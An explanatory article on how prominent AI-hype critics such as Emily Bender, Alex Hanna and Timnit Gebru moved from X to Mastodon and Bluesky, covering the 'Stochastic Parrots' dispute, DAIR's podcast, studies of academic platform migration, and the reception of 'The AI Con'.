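# How critics of AI hype moved from X to Bluesky, 2024 to 2025

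## The critics and the platforms they used before 2024

AI-hype critics are scholars and writers who argue that companies oversell what AI can do, and that this hides harm the technology already causes. Among the most prominent are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). For years they made much of their public argument on Twitter, the social network that Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X in July 2023. In late 2022 they began opening accounts on Mastodon, a network of separately run servers whose users can follow one another across servers, and they later joined Bluesky, a Twitter-like network built on an open protocol. They mostly kept their old accounts when they opened new ones, a practice known as multi-homing, which makes it harder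 to say where they "moved".

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Gebru's exit from Google

Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change the industry from within, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. She was already known for showing that facial recognition makes more mistakes on women and people of colour. At Google, she and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team whose researchers included Hanna. In 2020 Gebru, Bender and several others wrote a paper on large language models, systems that learn from huge quantities of text to predict missing or upcoming words. These models were growing quickly, from 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in Google's BERT to 1.57 trillion in Switch-C within about two years.

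In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) questioned whether building ever larger language models was worth the harm. They first cited an estimate by Emma Strubell's team that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The search accounts for most of that figure, so it is close to a worst case. A single training run of BERT needed about as much energy as a flight across America. They also objected to how the harms and benefits were distributed, since people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the brunt of climate change, yet nobody was building models of that size for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

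"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that even a very large sample of the internet is skewed. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. Filters can make the skew worse. A list of about 400 "bad words", meant to remove pornography, also removes much of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. The paper recommends that developers collect only as much text as they can document. It also cites research on Twitter, which had suspended people who received death threats while the accounts making the threats stayed up. People who feel unwelcome on the big sites and set up their own forums, the paper adds, are less likely to be represented in the training data. Within two years, some of the critics who wrote the paper were using a forum of their own.

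"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is best known for its argument about meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A model is trained only on the forms, so the paper argues that it can't learn the meanings, however well it learns which forms tend to go together. Readers find sense in the output because they can't help imagining that somebody meant something by fluent text. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it strings pieces of language together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". It attributes much of the danger to the absence of a person behind the text. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented members. Fluent translation can also hide errors, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

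Anyone can check the claims about energy and data, model by model. The claim about meaning is harder to test, because the authors treated high scores on tests of language understanding as skilled handling of form, so no score could count against the claim. Anyone who thinks understanding is just the ability to do such tasks well will reject that premise. The authors also suggested that the effort going into larger models might be leading research "down the garden path", though they did not predict that these models would stop improving. The large gains in ability since 2021 are evidence against that suggestion.

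Google's managers objected to the paper after Gebru and her co-authors had submitted it to a conference. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full the emails in which Gebru and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave their accounts. Gebru wrote that she had warned the company's publicity and policy staff before writing the paper and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment. She said a senior manager then told her, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, to retract it within days. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them. Dean wrote that the reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased.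 He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he had consulted, and had said she would otherwise agree on a date to leave, so Google would "accept and respect her decision to resign".

Both sides agree that Gebru made a conditional offer to leave, but they disagree about whether that amounts to resigning. Gebru had asked to settle the date after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back. Google gave as its reason an email she had sent to a list for women at the company, which it considered unworthy of a Google manager. That looks much more like a dismissal than like accepting notice.

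Much of this played out on Twitter. Gebru announced her exit there on the evening of 2 December 2020, writing "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies", according to Columbia Journalism Review. Hanna tweeted that it was "incredibly wild" to hear from a vice-president that your boss has resigned when she hasn't, DatacenterDynamics reported. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, tweeted that the company had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature review. Bender, whose tenure protected her, gave the draft to journalists but withheld the other authors' names, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). At an early count, 415 Google employees and 521 outsiders had signed a protest letter. By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 outsiders had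 signed, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported.

The published "Stochastic Parrots" paper lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides from a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited seven people, including Mitchell and three other Google researchers.

### DAIR and Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000

Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her exit. According to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation funded the institute, which was meant to do research independent of large technology companies, on questions set by the communities that AI affects. The "Distributed" in its name refers partly to geography. Two years later, DAIR had staff in 14 countries and encouraged them to stay where they were rather than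 move to a technology hub. In September 2026 Gebru was among the winners of the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize (Heimann, 2026, *Alternativer Nobelpreis geht an Frauen, die gegen mächtige Systeme kämpfen*).

Hanna's last day at Google was 2 February 2022, and Hanna joined DAIR as director of research the next day. Some reference works wrongly give February 2023, but both dates are in Hanna's resignation letter, published with Baker's in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (Hanna and Baker, 2022). The letter is typical of Hanna's sociology. In it, Hanna treats the complaints of mistreated employees as evidence of how a company really works, and describes Google and its rivals as organisations that maintain racial inequality through routine hiring and promotion. By that summer Hanna was explaining the institute's aims in AlgorithmWatch's *Rethinking AI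 As Community Work* (2022).

Bender and Hanna had already written together about the benchmarks researchers use to measure AI. On 31 August 2022 they began reading through "Can machines learn how to behave?", an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president working on AI, live on the streaming site Twitch. They finished it in three streams, which run to about two and three-quarter hours in total on DAIR's video server. They called the series Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, after Mystery Science Theater 3000, an American television show whose characters heckle bad films.

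The format has changed little. The hosts pick a text that makes large claims for AI, read it aloud and stop to rebut it, and they list their scholarly sources under the recording. For the fifth episode, about an essay contest run by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, they added a segment called "What in the Fresh AI Hell?", a quick review of shorter items, which listeners can now send in. Because of the fund's interest in the far future, the episode was an early part of the critics' quarrel with AI safety researchers. Other early episodes dealt with AI art, with three guests, and with Galactica, a model that Meta had built to write about science. Reading the text aloud lets listeners hear the claim before the rebuttal, but the hosts choose the passages, and Agüera y Arcas was not there to answer.

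In 2023 the hosts of DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* began releasing their streams as a podcast as well. DAIR put the first recordings on its own video server that February, and a newsletter followed. These channels gave the critics an audience that did not depend on who owned Twitter. The show's page lists over 230,000 downloads, but the count is undated.

### The first move, to Mastodon

After Musk took over Twitter at the end of October 2022, the critics' first alternative was Mastodon. Bender's account on DAIR's server, dair-community.social, dates from 4 November. Hanna and DAIR also have accounts there, and Fedi.Directory, a guide to Mastodon, lists Gebru's account.

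Mastodon has no central owner. Whoever runs a server decides who may open an account, sets the rules, and can block other servers whose users harass its own, while everyone on it can still follow and reply to people elsewhere. Running a server therefore let DAIR control moderation, which Twitter had never offered. It also gave DAIR addresses ending in its own name, so readers could tell that an account belonged to someone at the institute. This suits an organisation founded to be independent of large technology companies, though DAIR may have had simpler reasons. However, the operator has to pay for the machines and do the moderating, and running a server does not bring an audience.

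For academics in general, the problem with Mastodon was its audience. *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) tracked the weekly activity of 7,542 scholars who had added themselves to public lists of academics on Mastodon, from November 2022 to October 2023. The number who posted fell from 7,505 in the first month to 2,398 in the last. During the study, 1,237 were active only in November 2022, and only 35.4% kept posting for more than 300 days.

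Wang and colleagues also matched 100 scholars in the physical sciences and mathematics, among the fields where Mastodon was most popular, with their old X accounts. Of these, 86 were still active on X, and 54 of the 86 gave no Mastodon address anywhere easy to find. Those who stayed had about 11,000 followers on average, a figure raised by a few very large accounts, compared with about 850 for the few who had gone quiet. The scholars who stayed had more to lose by leaving, but the sample is too small to show that this was the reason. If anything, the study's main figures probably make Mastodon look more successful than it was, because everyone in the study had volunteered for a list of Mastodon users.

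DAIR's server offered another place to open an account. On 18 November 2022, the busiest day for tweets about the subject, one user complained that the academic servers had stopped accepting new ones. DAIR's server couldn't do much about the thinner conversation across the network. Bender was still posting there in March 2026, with posts drawing hundreds of reactions, which puts her among the third of users who kept posting.

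The break with Twitter was also incomplete. The descriptions under the show's early recordings list both hosts' Twitter and Mastodon addresses. Somebody updated the first description to advertise Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, before it came out in May 2025, but it still lists X and Mastodon and omits Bluesky. This may just be old text that nobody thought to change. But DAIR's Bluesky profile also directs readers to its Mastodon account, which looks deliberate.

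### How Bluesky works

Bluesky began as a project inside Twitter to design an open protocol, a set of shared rules that would let different companies run parts of one social network. It later became a separate company. Its interface looks much like Twitter's, and newcomers did not have to choose a server.

Until 6 February 2024, people could join Bluesky only by invitation. Mark Carrigan, an academic writing in October 2023, explained that each user received one invitation code a week to give away, so the network grew through relationships people already valued. He found it friendly and conversational, but couldn't tell how much of this came from its design and how much from its small size. When Musk said he planned to charge all users of X, 53,858 people joined Bluesky by the end of the next day, and they made up 5% of its membership. Carrigan also wondered whether the early users' manners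 would survive once invitations stopped being selective, or would irritate newcomers.

Carrigan thought custom feeds were Bluesky's most promising feature. X uses an algorithm to choose what most users see first, whereas on Bluesky anyone can write a rule for selecting and ordering posts and share it as a feed, and users can switch between feeds. Carrigan followed feeds for sociology and for the study of science and technology, and machine learning researchers had one called blueskAI. People in a field could therefore have a shared place to talk without all following one another.

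Starter packs, which Bluesky added in mid-2024, are shareable lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once. They address the problem that Wang and colleagues had identified on Mastodon, where people moved their accounts but not their connections. Blocklists also rely on shared lists, but they keep people apart. Anyone who subscribes to another user's blocklist mutes or blocks every account on it, including those the owner adds later. This saves subscribers a lot of work, but they have to trust the owner's judgement about people they may never have come across. Somebody whom a stranger adds to a popular blocklist can lose a large part of their potential audience.

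The firehose is Bluesky's open stream of public posts, carried as people write them. Anyone with modest technical skill can collect the posts without paying the company or asking the people who wrote them. Independent programmers need the firehose to build custom feeds, and it is very useful to researchers who study social media. It is equally open to anyone gathering text to train a language model, which was awkward for people who had left X partly because they distrusted AI companies.

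In *Why you should join Bluesky*, Maria Antoniak urged fellow computer scientists in August 2024 to join the platform, advised them against Mastodon, and called X a place full of trolls and scams. She also told them they could keep their old accounts.

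## The move from X to Bluesky and the dispute there over AI

Bender, Hanna and Gebru joined Bluesky much as Antoniak had advised, adding an account there and keeping at least some of their old ones elsewhere. The exact dates of their first posts there are unclear, as is when Bender and Hanna last posted regularly on X, but the notes under their podcast episodes and a few surviving posts narrow the dates down.

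### When the critics moved

For Bender and Hanna, the best evidence is the list of accounts at the end of their podcast's show notes. When DAIR released the first episodes in May and June 2023, the list began with Bender's Twitter address. Notes that DAIR wrote shortly before *The AI Con* came out in May 2025 give Bluesky and Mastodon addresses for both hosts, but an X address only for Hanna. At some point in those two years, then, someone removed Bender's address and left Hanna's. The notes still listed the same five accounts in November 2026, though Hanna may have stopped posting on X without removing the link.

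The list can't date the change more closely, because DAIR also puts the current version under old episodes. In DAIR's podcast feed of May 2026, even the first episode, from August 2022, links to Bluesky accounts. The references are more useful, since each episode has its own. In May 2024, Bender and a guest host linked to a Bluesky post criticising a dating app's plans for AI. The next episode linked to two posts on X and one on Mastodon. At least one person working on the show was therefore reading Bluesky about six months before the rush that followed the US election, though anyone can link to a post without an account. The show was still drawing on several networks in March 2026, when an episode cited posts on Bluesky, X and LinkedIn.

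By late 2025 Bender was using Bluesky daily, and she posted or reposted there on each of the five days from 6 to 10 November (Bender, 2025). In one thread she complained about having to dismiss Acrobat's offers of AI help while commenting on her students' work, and called the effort of opting out "executive function theft". Another user praised the phrase within about 15 minutes, and Bender reposted the praise. She seems to have enjoyed Mastodon less. In a post pinned to her profile there, she wrote that she used Mastodon for public scholarship, as she had used Twitter, but that people kept explaining things to her that she already knew, "which is exhausting". That may be part of Bluesky's appeal for her, although the post doesn't compare the two.

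Gebru's case is less clear. According to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Expresses Desire to Transition from Twitter to Alternative Platforms* (2025), she posted on X on 3 March 2025 about leaving it, and mentioned Mastodon and Bluesky as alternatives. This is a poor source. It first describes her as considering leaving and then as announcing it, claims the post raised the prices of several cryptocurrencies, and gives the price of bitcoin as $48,000 when it was above $80,000. The most credible detail is her X display name, which the article reproduces and which she had changed to direct readers to her Mastodon and Bluesky accounts.

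Whatever Gebru wrote in March, she kept posting on X. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Highlights AI Ethics Controversy on X* (2025) links to a post of 5 December 2025 in which she criticised another commentator on AI. The number in the post's address encodes the time of posting, 8:33 that morning GMT, which matches the item.

On Bluesky, Gebru has written long threads about the word "AI". She objects that it covers both ChatGPT and a model carefully trained to translate between two particular languages, and she credits Bender and Hanna with advising people to name the specific thing instead. She has also named a Google vice-president as the author of the confidential letter telling her and her colleagues to retract the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. A mirror of her posts on a third network, probably Mastodon, includes some from September 2026 or later, so she joined Bluesky without leaving that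 network.

### How many academics joined

Most academics who joined Bluesky also kept X. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, looked for 276,431 scholars with X accounts among 16.7 million Bluesky accounts, up to 10 December 2024. They searched by name, handle and profile description for up to 30 candidates per scholar, then used a language model trained on hand-checked pairs to decide whether any candidate was the same person. Only 53% of the scholars they matched had kept the same handle, so comparing handles alone would have missed almost half. The model was right on about 96% of test pairs, but the initial search missed roughly one true match in ten, so the study probably undercounts the scholars who joined.

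By this count 18% had joined. Among those who had used X at all since the start of 2024, the figure was 27%. It also varied a lot by field:

| Field | Share who had joined Bluesky |
|---|---|
| Medicine and health | 13.3% |
| Physical sciences | 14.6% |
| Engineering and computer science | 15.7% |
| Social sciences | 26.8% |
| Arts and humanities | 31.3% |

Hanna, a sociologist, would have found many colleagues on Bluesky. But many of the people whose claims the critics dispute work in computer science, and more than four in five scholars in the group of fields that includes it had not joined.

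About half of the scholars who joined Bluesky did so before 6 February 2024, while it was still invitation-only, compared with about a fifth of its general membership. On X, these early arrivals had 59% more followers and 62% more posts than the scholars who joined later. The largest surge followed the US presidential election in November 2024.

Quelle and colleagues also checked whether the topics scholars had posted about on X predicted who would join Bluesky. Scholars who had mentioned AI were 4.7 percentage points more likely to join, after controlling for field, country, gender, how much they posted and the other topics they mentioned. The difference was the same for affirmative action, 5.2 points for Twitter itself, and only 1.2 points for Elon Musk, less than for cooking. These results don't show that people worried about AI went to Bluesky, because a single post containing a term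 such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT" counted as a mention of AI, whatever its tone.

The study's main question was whether people joined Bluesky because their contacts did. This is hard to answer because friends tend to be alike and react to the same news, so they may move together without influencing each other. A Brazilian court order suspending X nationwide on 30 August 2024 offered a way around this problem, because it pushed Brazilians towards Bluesky for reasons unrelated to the preferences of scholars elsewhere. About 7% of the 4,021 Brazilian scholars joined within 30 days, compared with 0.37% across the whole network.

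Quelle and colleagues then compared scholars outside Brazil by how many Brazilians they followed. Before the ban, the groups joined Bluesky at similar rates. Afterwards, those who followed four or more Brazilians were over 7% more likely to join than those who followed none, and two-thirds of the difference arose in the first week. This is good evidence that contacts influence who joins, though the effect is small in absolute terms because very few scholars outside Brazil joined in any given month.

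A second analysis, covering the whole period, paired scholars who had just seen a contact join Bluesky with similar scholars who had not. The chance of joining roughly doubled the day after a contact's move and returned to normal within a week. An estimated 64% of moves spread this way, from a single contact. Events such as the election prompted another 32%, and fewer than 4% depended on several contacts having moved. These shares are rough because the classifier that produced them was trained on simulated moves and often confused one kind with another. Still, they suggest that a well-connected critic could have drawn people to Bluesky one at a time, without anyone organising a joint departure.

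The authors think a single contact was enough because people could easily try Bluesky without giving up X. By early 2025, 18.6% of the scholars who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not joined. About two-thirds of the joiners still had X accounts that the study classes as active. That share may be too high, because the study appears to judge activity by how many posts an account had added since 2022, so someone who stopped posting on X after joining Bluesky could still count as active. But even on a stricter measure, opening a Bluesky account would be weak evidence that a scholar had left X.

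*Scientists No Longer Find Twitter Professionally Useful, and Have Switched to Bluesky*, Shiffman and Wester's 2025 survey of 813 scientists, science educators and science communicators, found a much more complete move away from X. Of the respondents, 39.9% had deleted their X accounts, another 48% had kept them but used them much less or not at all, and only 11.4% were still active there. Three-quarters of those who had used X for professional networking said it had become much less useful for that. When asked why they had tried Bluesky, 43.5% wrote that somebody had invited them or that other scientists were going, which fits what Quelle and colleagues found about contacts. Another 30% mentioned their dislike of Musk.

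The survey's figures don't represent scientists in general. Only Bluesky users could take part, which excluded anyone who had stayed only on X or left for Mastodon instead. Shiffman also recruited largely through his own accounts, and he had publicly advised scientists to leave X. His recruitment method probably explains much of why the share who had deleted their X accounts is more than twice what Quelle and colleagues found. The survey is more useful for showing when respondents moved. Nearly half had joined Bluesky in 2023, but about three-quarters said they began using it more than X in 2024, and 30% picked November 2024.

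Neither study counted AI-hype critics as a group, so these figures don't show whether the critics moved more completely than other academics or less so.

### The dataset of one million posts

On 26 November 2024, three weeks after the election, an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for machine learning research. The posts came from Bluesky's open data stream, known as the firehose. Many users were furious. The employee removed the dataset within a day and apologised, conceding that it fell short on transparency and consent. Some people still sent abuse. Others put people who worked on AI on blocklists, including researchers who had nothing to do with the dataset.

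The users who objected had a reasonable case. They had written for other people on Bluesky, and nobody had asked whether they minded their posts being used for machine learning. Copying also takes away some of their control, because deleting a post doesn't remove it from copies that others have already downloaded.

Defenders of the dataset replied that the posts were public. An AI company could collect far more than a million of them from the firehose without telling anyone, they argued, so people were angry at someone for having been open about it. Others posted larger collections within days. This is a good argument that removing one dataset didn't protect anyone's posts, but it doesn't show that publishing the dataset was considerate, because people can accept that strangers will read what they write and still object to a particular use of it.

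Social scientists rely on the same openness. Quelle and colleagues collected profiles, posts and lists of contacts from Bluesky's public interface, up to a cut-off two weeks after the dispute, and linked many of them to people's accounts on X. This is in some ways more intrusive than collecting a sample of posts. But they had put the study through an ethics review, and they do not publicly share raw data that could identify anyone. If that is acceptable, collecting public posts without asking is not always wrong, and much depends on the purpose and on who can see the data.

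There is no evidence that Bender, Hanna or Gebru took part in the abuse or drew up the blocklists. Their earlier work doesn't settle the dispute either. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper urged developers to collect only as much text as they could document, and a million posts is few enough to document well, but the objection about consent is separate.

Margaret Mitchell was both a critic of AI hype and Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist. She had worked on that paper with Bender and Gebru, and that May she had joined Bender as guest host of the podcast for an episode arguing that fears of deceptive AI were hype. Anyone who blocked the company's whole staff would have blocked her as well. Blocklists spare people unwanted contact, which matters a lot to someone facing harassment, but a list based on employer or profession can also block people who largely agree with its subscribers.

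### Attie and what users think of AI

In March 2026 Bluesky's developers released Attie, a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to help people create custom feeds. Within days, Attie's account was the second most blocked on the network, according to *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). News reports attributed this to an anti-AI user base.

The ranking is evidence of hostility, but it is hard to say how much. Blocking takes little effort, and users don't have to give a reason. Blocklists may also have raised Attie's position, depending on how the ranking treats subscriptions. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that some people might dislike relying on a large AI company or worry about what the tool does with their data, while others might simply think that Bluesky already had enough ways to make a feed. They did not ask the people who had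 blocked Attie.

Between June and August 2026, researchers interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, 16 of whom used Bluesky. They asked each person to think aloud about seven possible uses of generative AI, such as writing a post from notes, making a picture to go with it, correcting its grammar or choosing what appears in a feed. Few participants were simply for or against AI. One raised objections about labour, copyright and environmental justice, similar to those of the AI-hype critics, but was open to AI for translation and for describing images to people who can't see them. Another was happy for AI to shorten an announcement but not something in which a person had "poured out [their] heart". A third distinguished between a small model running on local equipment and one that would send private messages to an outside company.

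Some participants changed their minds during the interviews. One began with "AI bad!" and said by the end that their view had definitely changed, while another said their basic stance had stayed much the same. The interviews themselves may have produced some of this softening, because they lasted up to an hour and presented people with a series of potentially useful applications. The participants were also volunteers, and 12 of the 20 had some technical experience with these networks, so the interviews don't show how common any view is on Bluesky. But they do help explain the reaction to Attie, because they show that a person can be quick to block an AI account and still, when asked, want AI to translate posts.

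One participant, who helps run a Mastodon server, suggested letting people signal whether they are comfortable with AI systems taking in their posts. With such a setting in 2024, the Hugging Face employee would have known whose posts to leave out, though anyone could still have ignored it.

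## "The AI Con" and the podcast, 2025 to 2026

Bender and Hanna made their fullest case against AI in *The AI Con*, a book for general readers published in May 2025. They had worked out much of it on the podcast, where they kept applying it to new claims about AI through 2026. By December 2026, the part of their argument about what AI can do had held up much worse than the part about who gains from it.

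### What the book argues

Bender and Hanna's argument starts with the name "AI", which they think is a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies. Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the phrase in 1955, in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth. They needed a label that covered work on programming languages, neural networks and several other problems, appealed to a funder and set them apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The label now covers software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, transcribes speech, matches photographs of faces or writes text. Bender considers this breadth part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that one technology can do all these things. According to Walters's *The ouroboros of hype* (2025), Bender and Hanna would rather people talked about "automation"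 and said exactly which human activity a product automates. They also offer ruder substitutes, such as "mathy maths".

Bender and Hanna explain why people believe AI hype by retelling the argument from "Stochastic Parrots" that readers imagine a mind behind fluent text. One of their examples is Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. He was horrified by how easily people misunderstood it and remained a critic of AI for the rest of his life.

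Companies profit from the misunderstanding. According to Penguin's summary of *The AI Con*, they use hype to justify taking people's data and to turn meaningful work into worse jobs. Bender and Hanna don't expect AI to replace most workers, but they do expect that "it will make your job a lot shittier" (quoted by Kirkus Reviews). An employer who says a machine can do the work has a reason to cut staff or pay, whether or not the machine can do it, and somebody still has to correct the output. Much of the labour behind AI is also out of sight. Badly paid workers label data for firms such as Sama and Scale AI, and "driverless" taxis usually need help from remote drivers.

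The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is one of the book's best examples. Screenwriters earn less for rewriting a script than for writing a new one. According to Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con* (2025), studios planned to pay writers the lower rate for "rewriting" AI-produced scripts, even when the changes effectively made a new script. If the AI draft is useless, the writer does the whole job for less money. If the draft is good, the writer has less to do, but the studio still decides who keeps the saving. Either way, the pay cut comes from how the contract classifies the work. The writers, who were also striking over streaming payments and staffing, won terms under which AI text does not count as source material, so studios can't use it to reduce a writer's credit. The example is therefore an argument for unions however good AI becomes at writing scripts.

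Other chapters deal with public services, education, art, journalism and science. Facial recognition leads police to the wrong suspects, especially people of colour, and risk scores count against defendants seeking release before trial. Governments may underfund social services because a chatbot looks like a cheap replacement. Bender and Hanna predict that privileged students will use AI supervised by attentive teachers, while most students will get it instead of a teacher's time. They accept some uses of machine learning, including spell-checking and processing medical images.

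The last chapter lists questions to ask when somebody introduces an AI product, as a form of "everyday resistance". Bender and Hanna also recommend mockery, which they discussed in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, and refusing to use the tools. Someone writing an email can refuse to use AI, but a defendant can't refuse to be scored by a court, so the argument also needs collective remedies. By May 2026 DAIR had launched a Luddite Lab where workers organise against automation. The laws that the hosts pick as good news on the podcast are mostly specific prohibitions. In 2026 they included Norway's near-ban on AI in elementary schools and Minnesota's ban on apps that make fake nude pictures.

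### The launch

Harper published *The AI Con* in the United States on 13 May 2025, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain. Five days before the American release, Bender and Hanna held an online launch on Twitch with the journalist Vauhini Vara and took questions from regular listeners. *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2025), a year-end issue of the podcast's newsletter, ranks the recording first among the show's ten most-listened-to episodes of the year but gives no audience figures.

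Much of the other promotion was also audio. The authors appeared on WFMU's *Techtonic* (2025), a weekly radio show about technology, and in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*. The website of *The AI Con* carries praise from the journalist Karen Hao, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, and Gebru, who has ties to the authors.

Neither publisher appears to have released sales figures, and nothing public shows how many readers came from Bluesky. Penguin lists a British paperback for 2026, but publishers often plan a paperback before they know how the first edition will sell. The podcast's ranking shows only that the launch was popular with the show's listeners.

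There is better evidence that the podcast used material from Bluesky. The references for an August 2026 episode include a Bluesky thread by Bender and an article about whether AI could be conscious. But the show notes advertise the hosts' Bluesky accounts, so even a jump in followers around the launch would not show whether the podcast or Bluesky had brought in readers.

### The debate with Sébastien Bubeck

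On 25 March 2025, seven weeks before the book came out, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck was lead author on "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", an influential 2023 paper on large language models. They debated whether such models understand or only mimic their training data. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) gives both sides.

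Bender repeated her argument that a model learns only from the form of words, whereas people also draw on context and cues from the speaker. She said the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, with the relevant data open to inspection. She thought that putting text in and getting text out mainly tests how closely a system models its training data, though it may look like a test of reasoning.

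Bubeck replied that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He pointed to rapid progress, from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone, but he thought benchmarks could not show understanding. He said a person has to question the system and see how deep it can go. Bender distrusted benchmarks too, because any test selects a small part of the world. They disagreed about whether anything else a model produced could show that it understands.

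Bender closed by calling for refusal in schools, healthcare and the legal system, where she said synthetic text is worse than nothing. Bubeck said the models were both parrot and spark, and that mathematicians would not accept a breakthrough from a model until humans fully understood it. He was excited to see what the next three years would bring. About a year and a half later, AI proved one of the best-known conjectures in computer science.

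### What reviewers thought

Most of the trade reviews were favourable. Library Journal's reviewer accepted the claim about marketing in *The AI Con* and praised the book as a "thorough, witty, and accessible argument against AI". Walters, who edits the design magazine *Eye*, liked its humour and source-checking, and recommended it as one of the best places to start. Publishers Weekly was more reserved, saying the narrative sometimes came close to "an undigested series of anecdotes".

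That complaint also matters for the podcast. Bender keeps a spreadsheet of bad news about AI. By December 2025 it had 2,154 entries, 1,149 of them published that year. The hosts had discussed only 190 of those on air. A collection like this can show what can go wrong, but it can't show how often AI tools fail, because nobody adds the cases where they worked.

The most detailed attack was *Book Review*, written by a lawyer for LLRX, a site about legal technology. It credits Bender and Hanna with identifying real problems, such as energy use and the loss of in-person mentoring, but calls the book "a polemic disguised as analysis" and prefers *AI Snake Oil* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which acknowledges that generative AI is already useful. One objection is that Bender and Hanna group older systems, such as credit scoring and facial recognition, with language models, which is awkward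 because they accuse the industry of doing the same. If "AI" is not one technology, a biased risk score is not evidence against a chatbot. They could answer that the same kinds of institution buy both and impose them on people with little say, but that argument is about power, not how well either works.

Another objection is that the authors dislike how generative AI works so much that they won't admit it can produce good results. When the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him make the most of a short visit to Paris, they advised Kantrowitz, who doesn't speak French, to forget efficiency, look at French newspapers and ask people there for tips. They gave him reasonable travel advice but didn't dispute that ChatGPT had helped him.

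LLRX's reviewer also found that the book quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about teaching with AI, without naming him, although the authors promise in the preface to give credit where it is due. This criticism is fair, since they pride themselves on their footnotes. But the reviewer goes too far in saying they claim AI is always worthless, which is hard to reconcile with the uses they accept. The reviewer also goes too far in doubting their technical background, since Bender directs a master's programme in computational linguistics.

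Bender and Hanna do not seem to have replied to this review. The newsletter issue after the 2025 round-up was titled "Resistance Isn't Denialism", so they were at least aware of the general charge.

### AI mathematics and the claims about ability

In January 2025 the podcast covered o3, an OpenAI model with a record score on ARC, a puzzle benchmark that some people treated as a measure of human-like thinking. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *Sam Altman's Fever Dream*, wrote that the model was "allegedly" breaking records. That July they devoted an episode to "vibe coding", in which people let a model write their software, and warned listeners to keep it away from their code. In May 2026 they still treated the usefulness of language models for programming as a myth to debunk. Guests such as the security engineer Susanna Cox raised real dangers, but by then the broader dismissal of language models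 for programming was out of date.

Mathematics is a harder test for the critics, because marketing can't change whether a proof is right. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for a whole family of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the text unclear and thought it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". But the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Rumours of the proof had already led three computer scientists to rush to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's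 *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

Bender can still maintain that the model understood nothing. Lean checks proofs purely by their form, so formal mathematics is the one place where a system that handles only form should be able to get everything right. But the proof does undermine her suggestion in the debate that a model's answers mainly reflect how closely it matches its training data. Nobody had proved the conjecture, so the data contained no proof to copy. Bubeck was also wrong on one point, since Lean could establish that the proof was correct before people understood it.

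In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson announced it under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* and then had to explain to indignant readers on social media that the insult was a joke.

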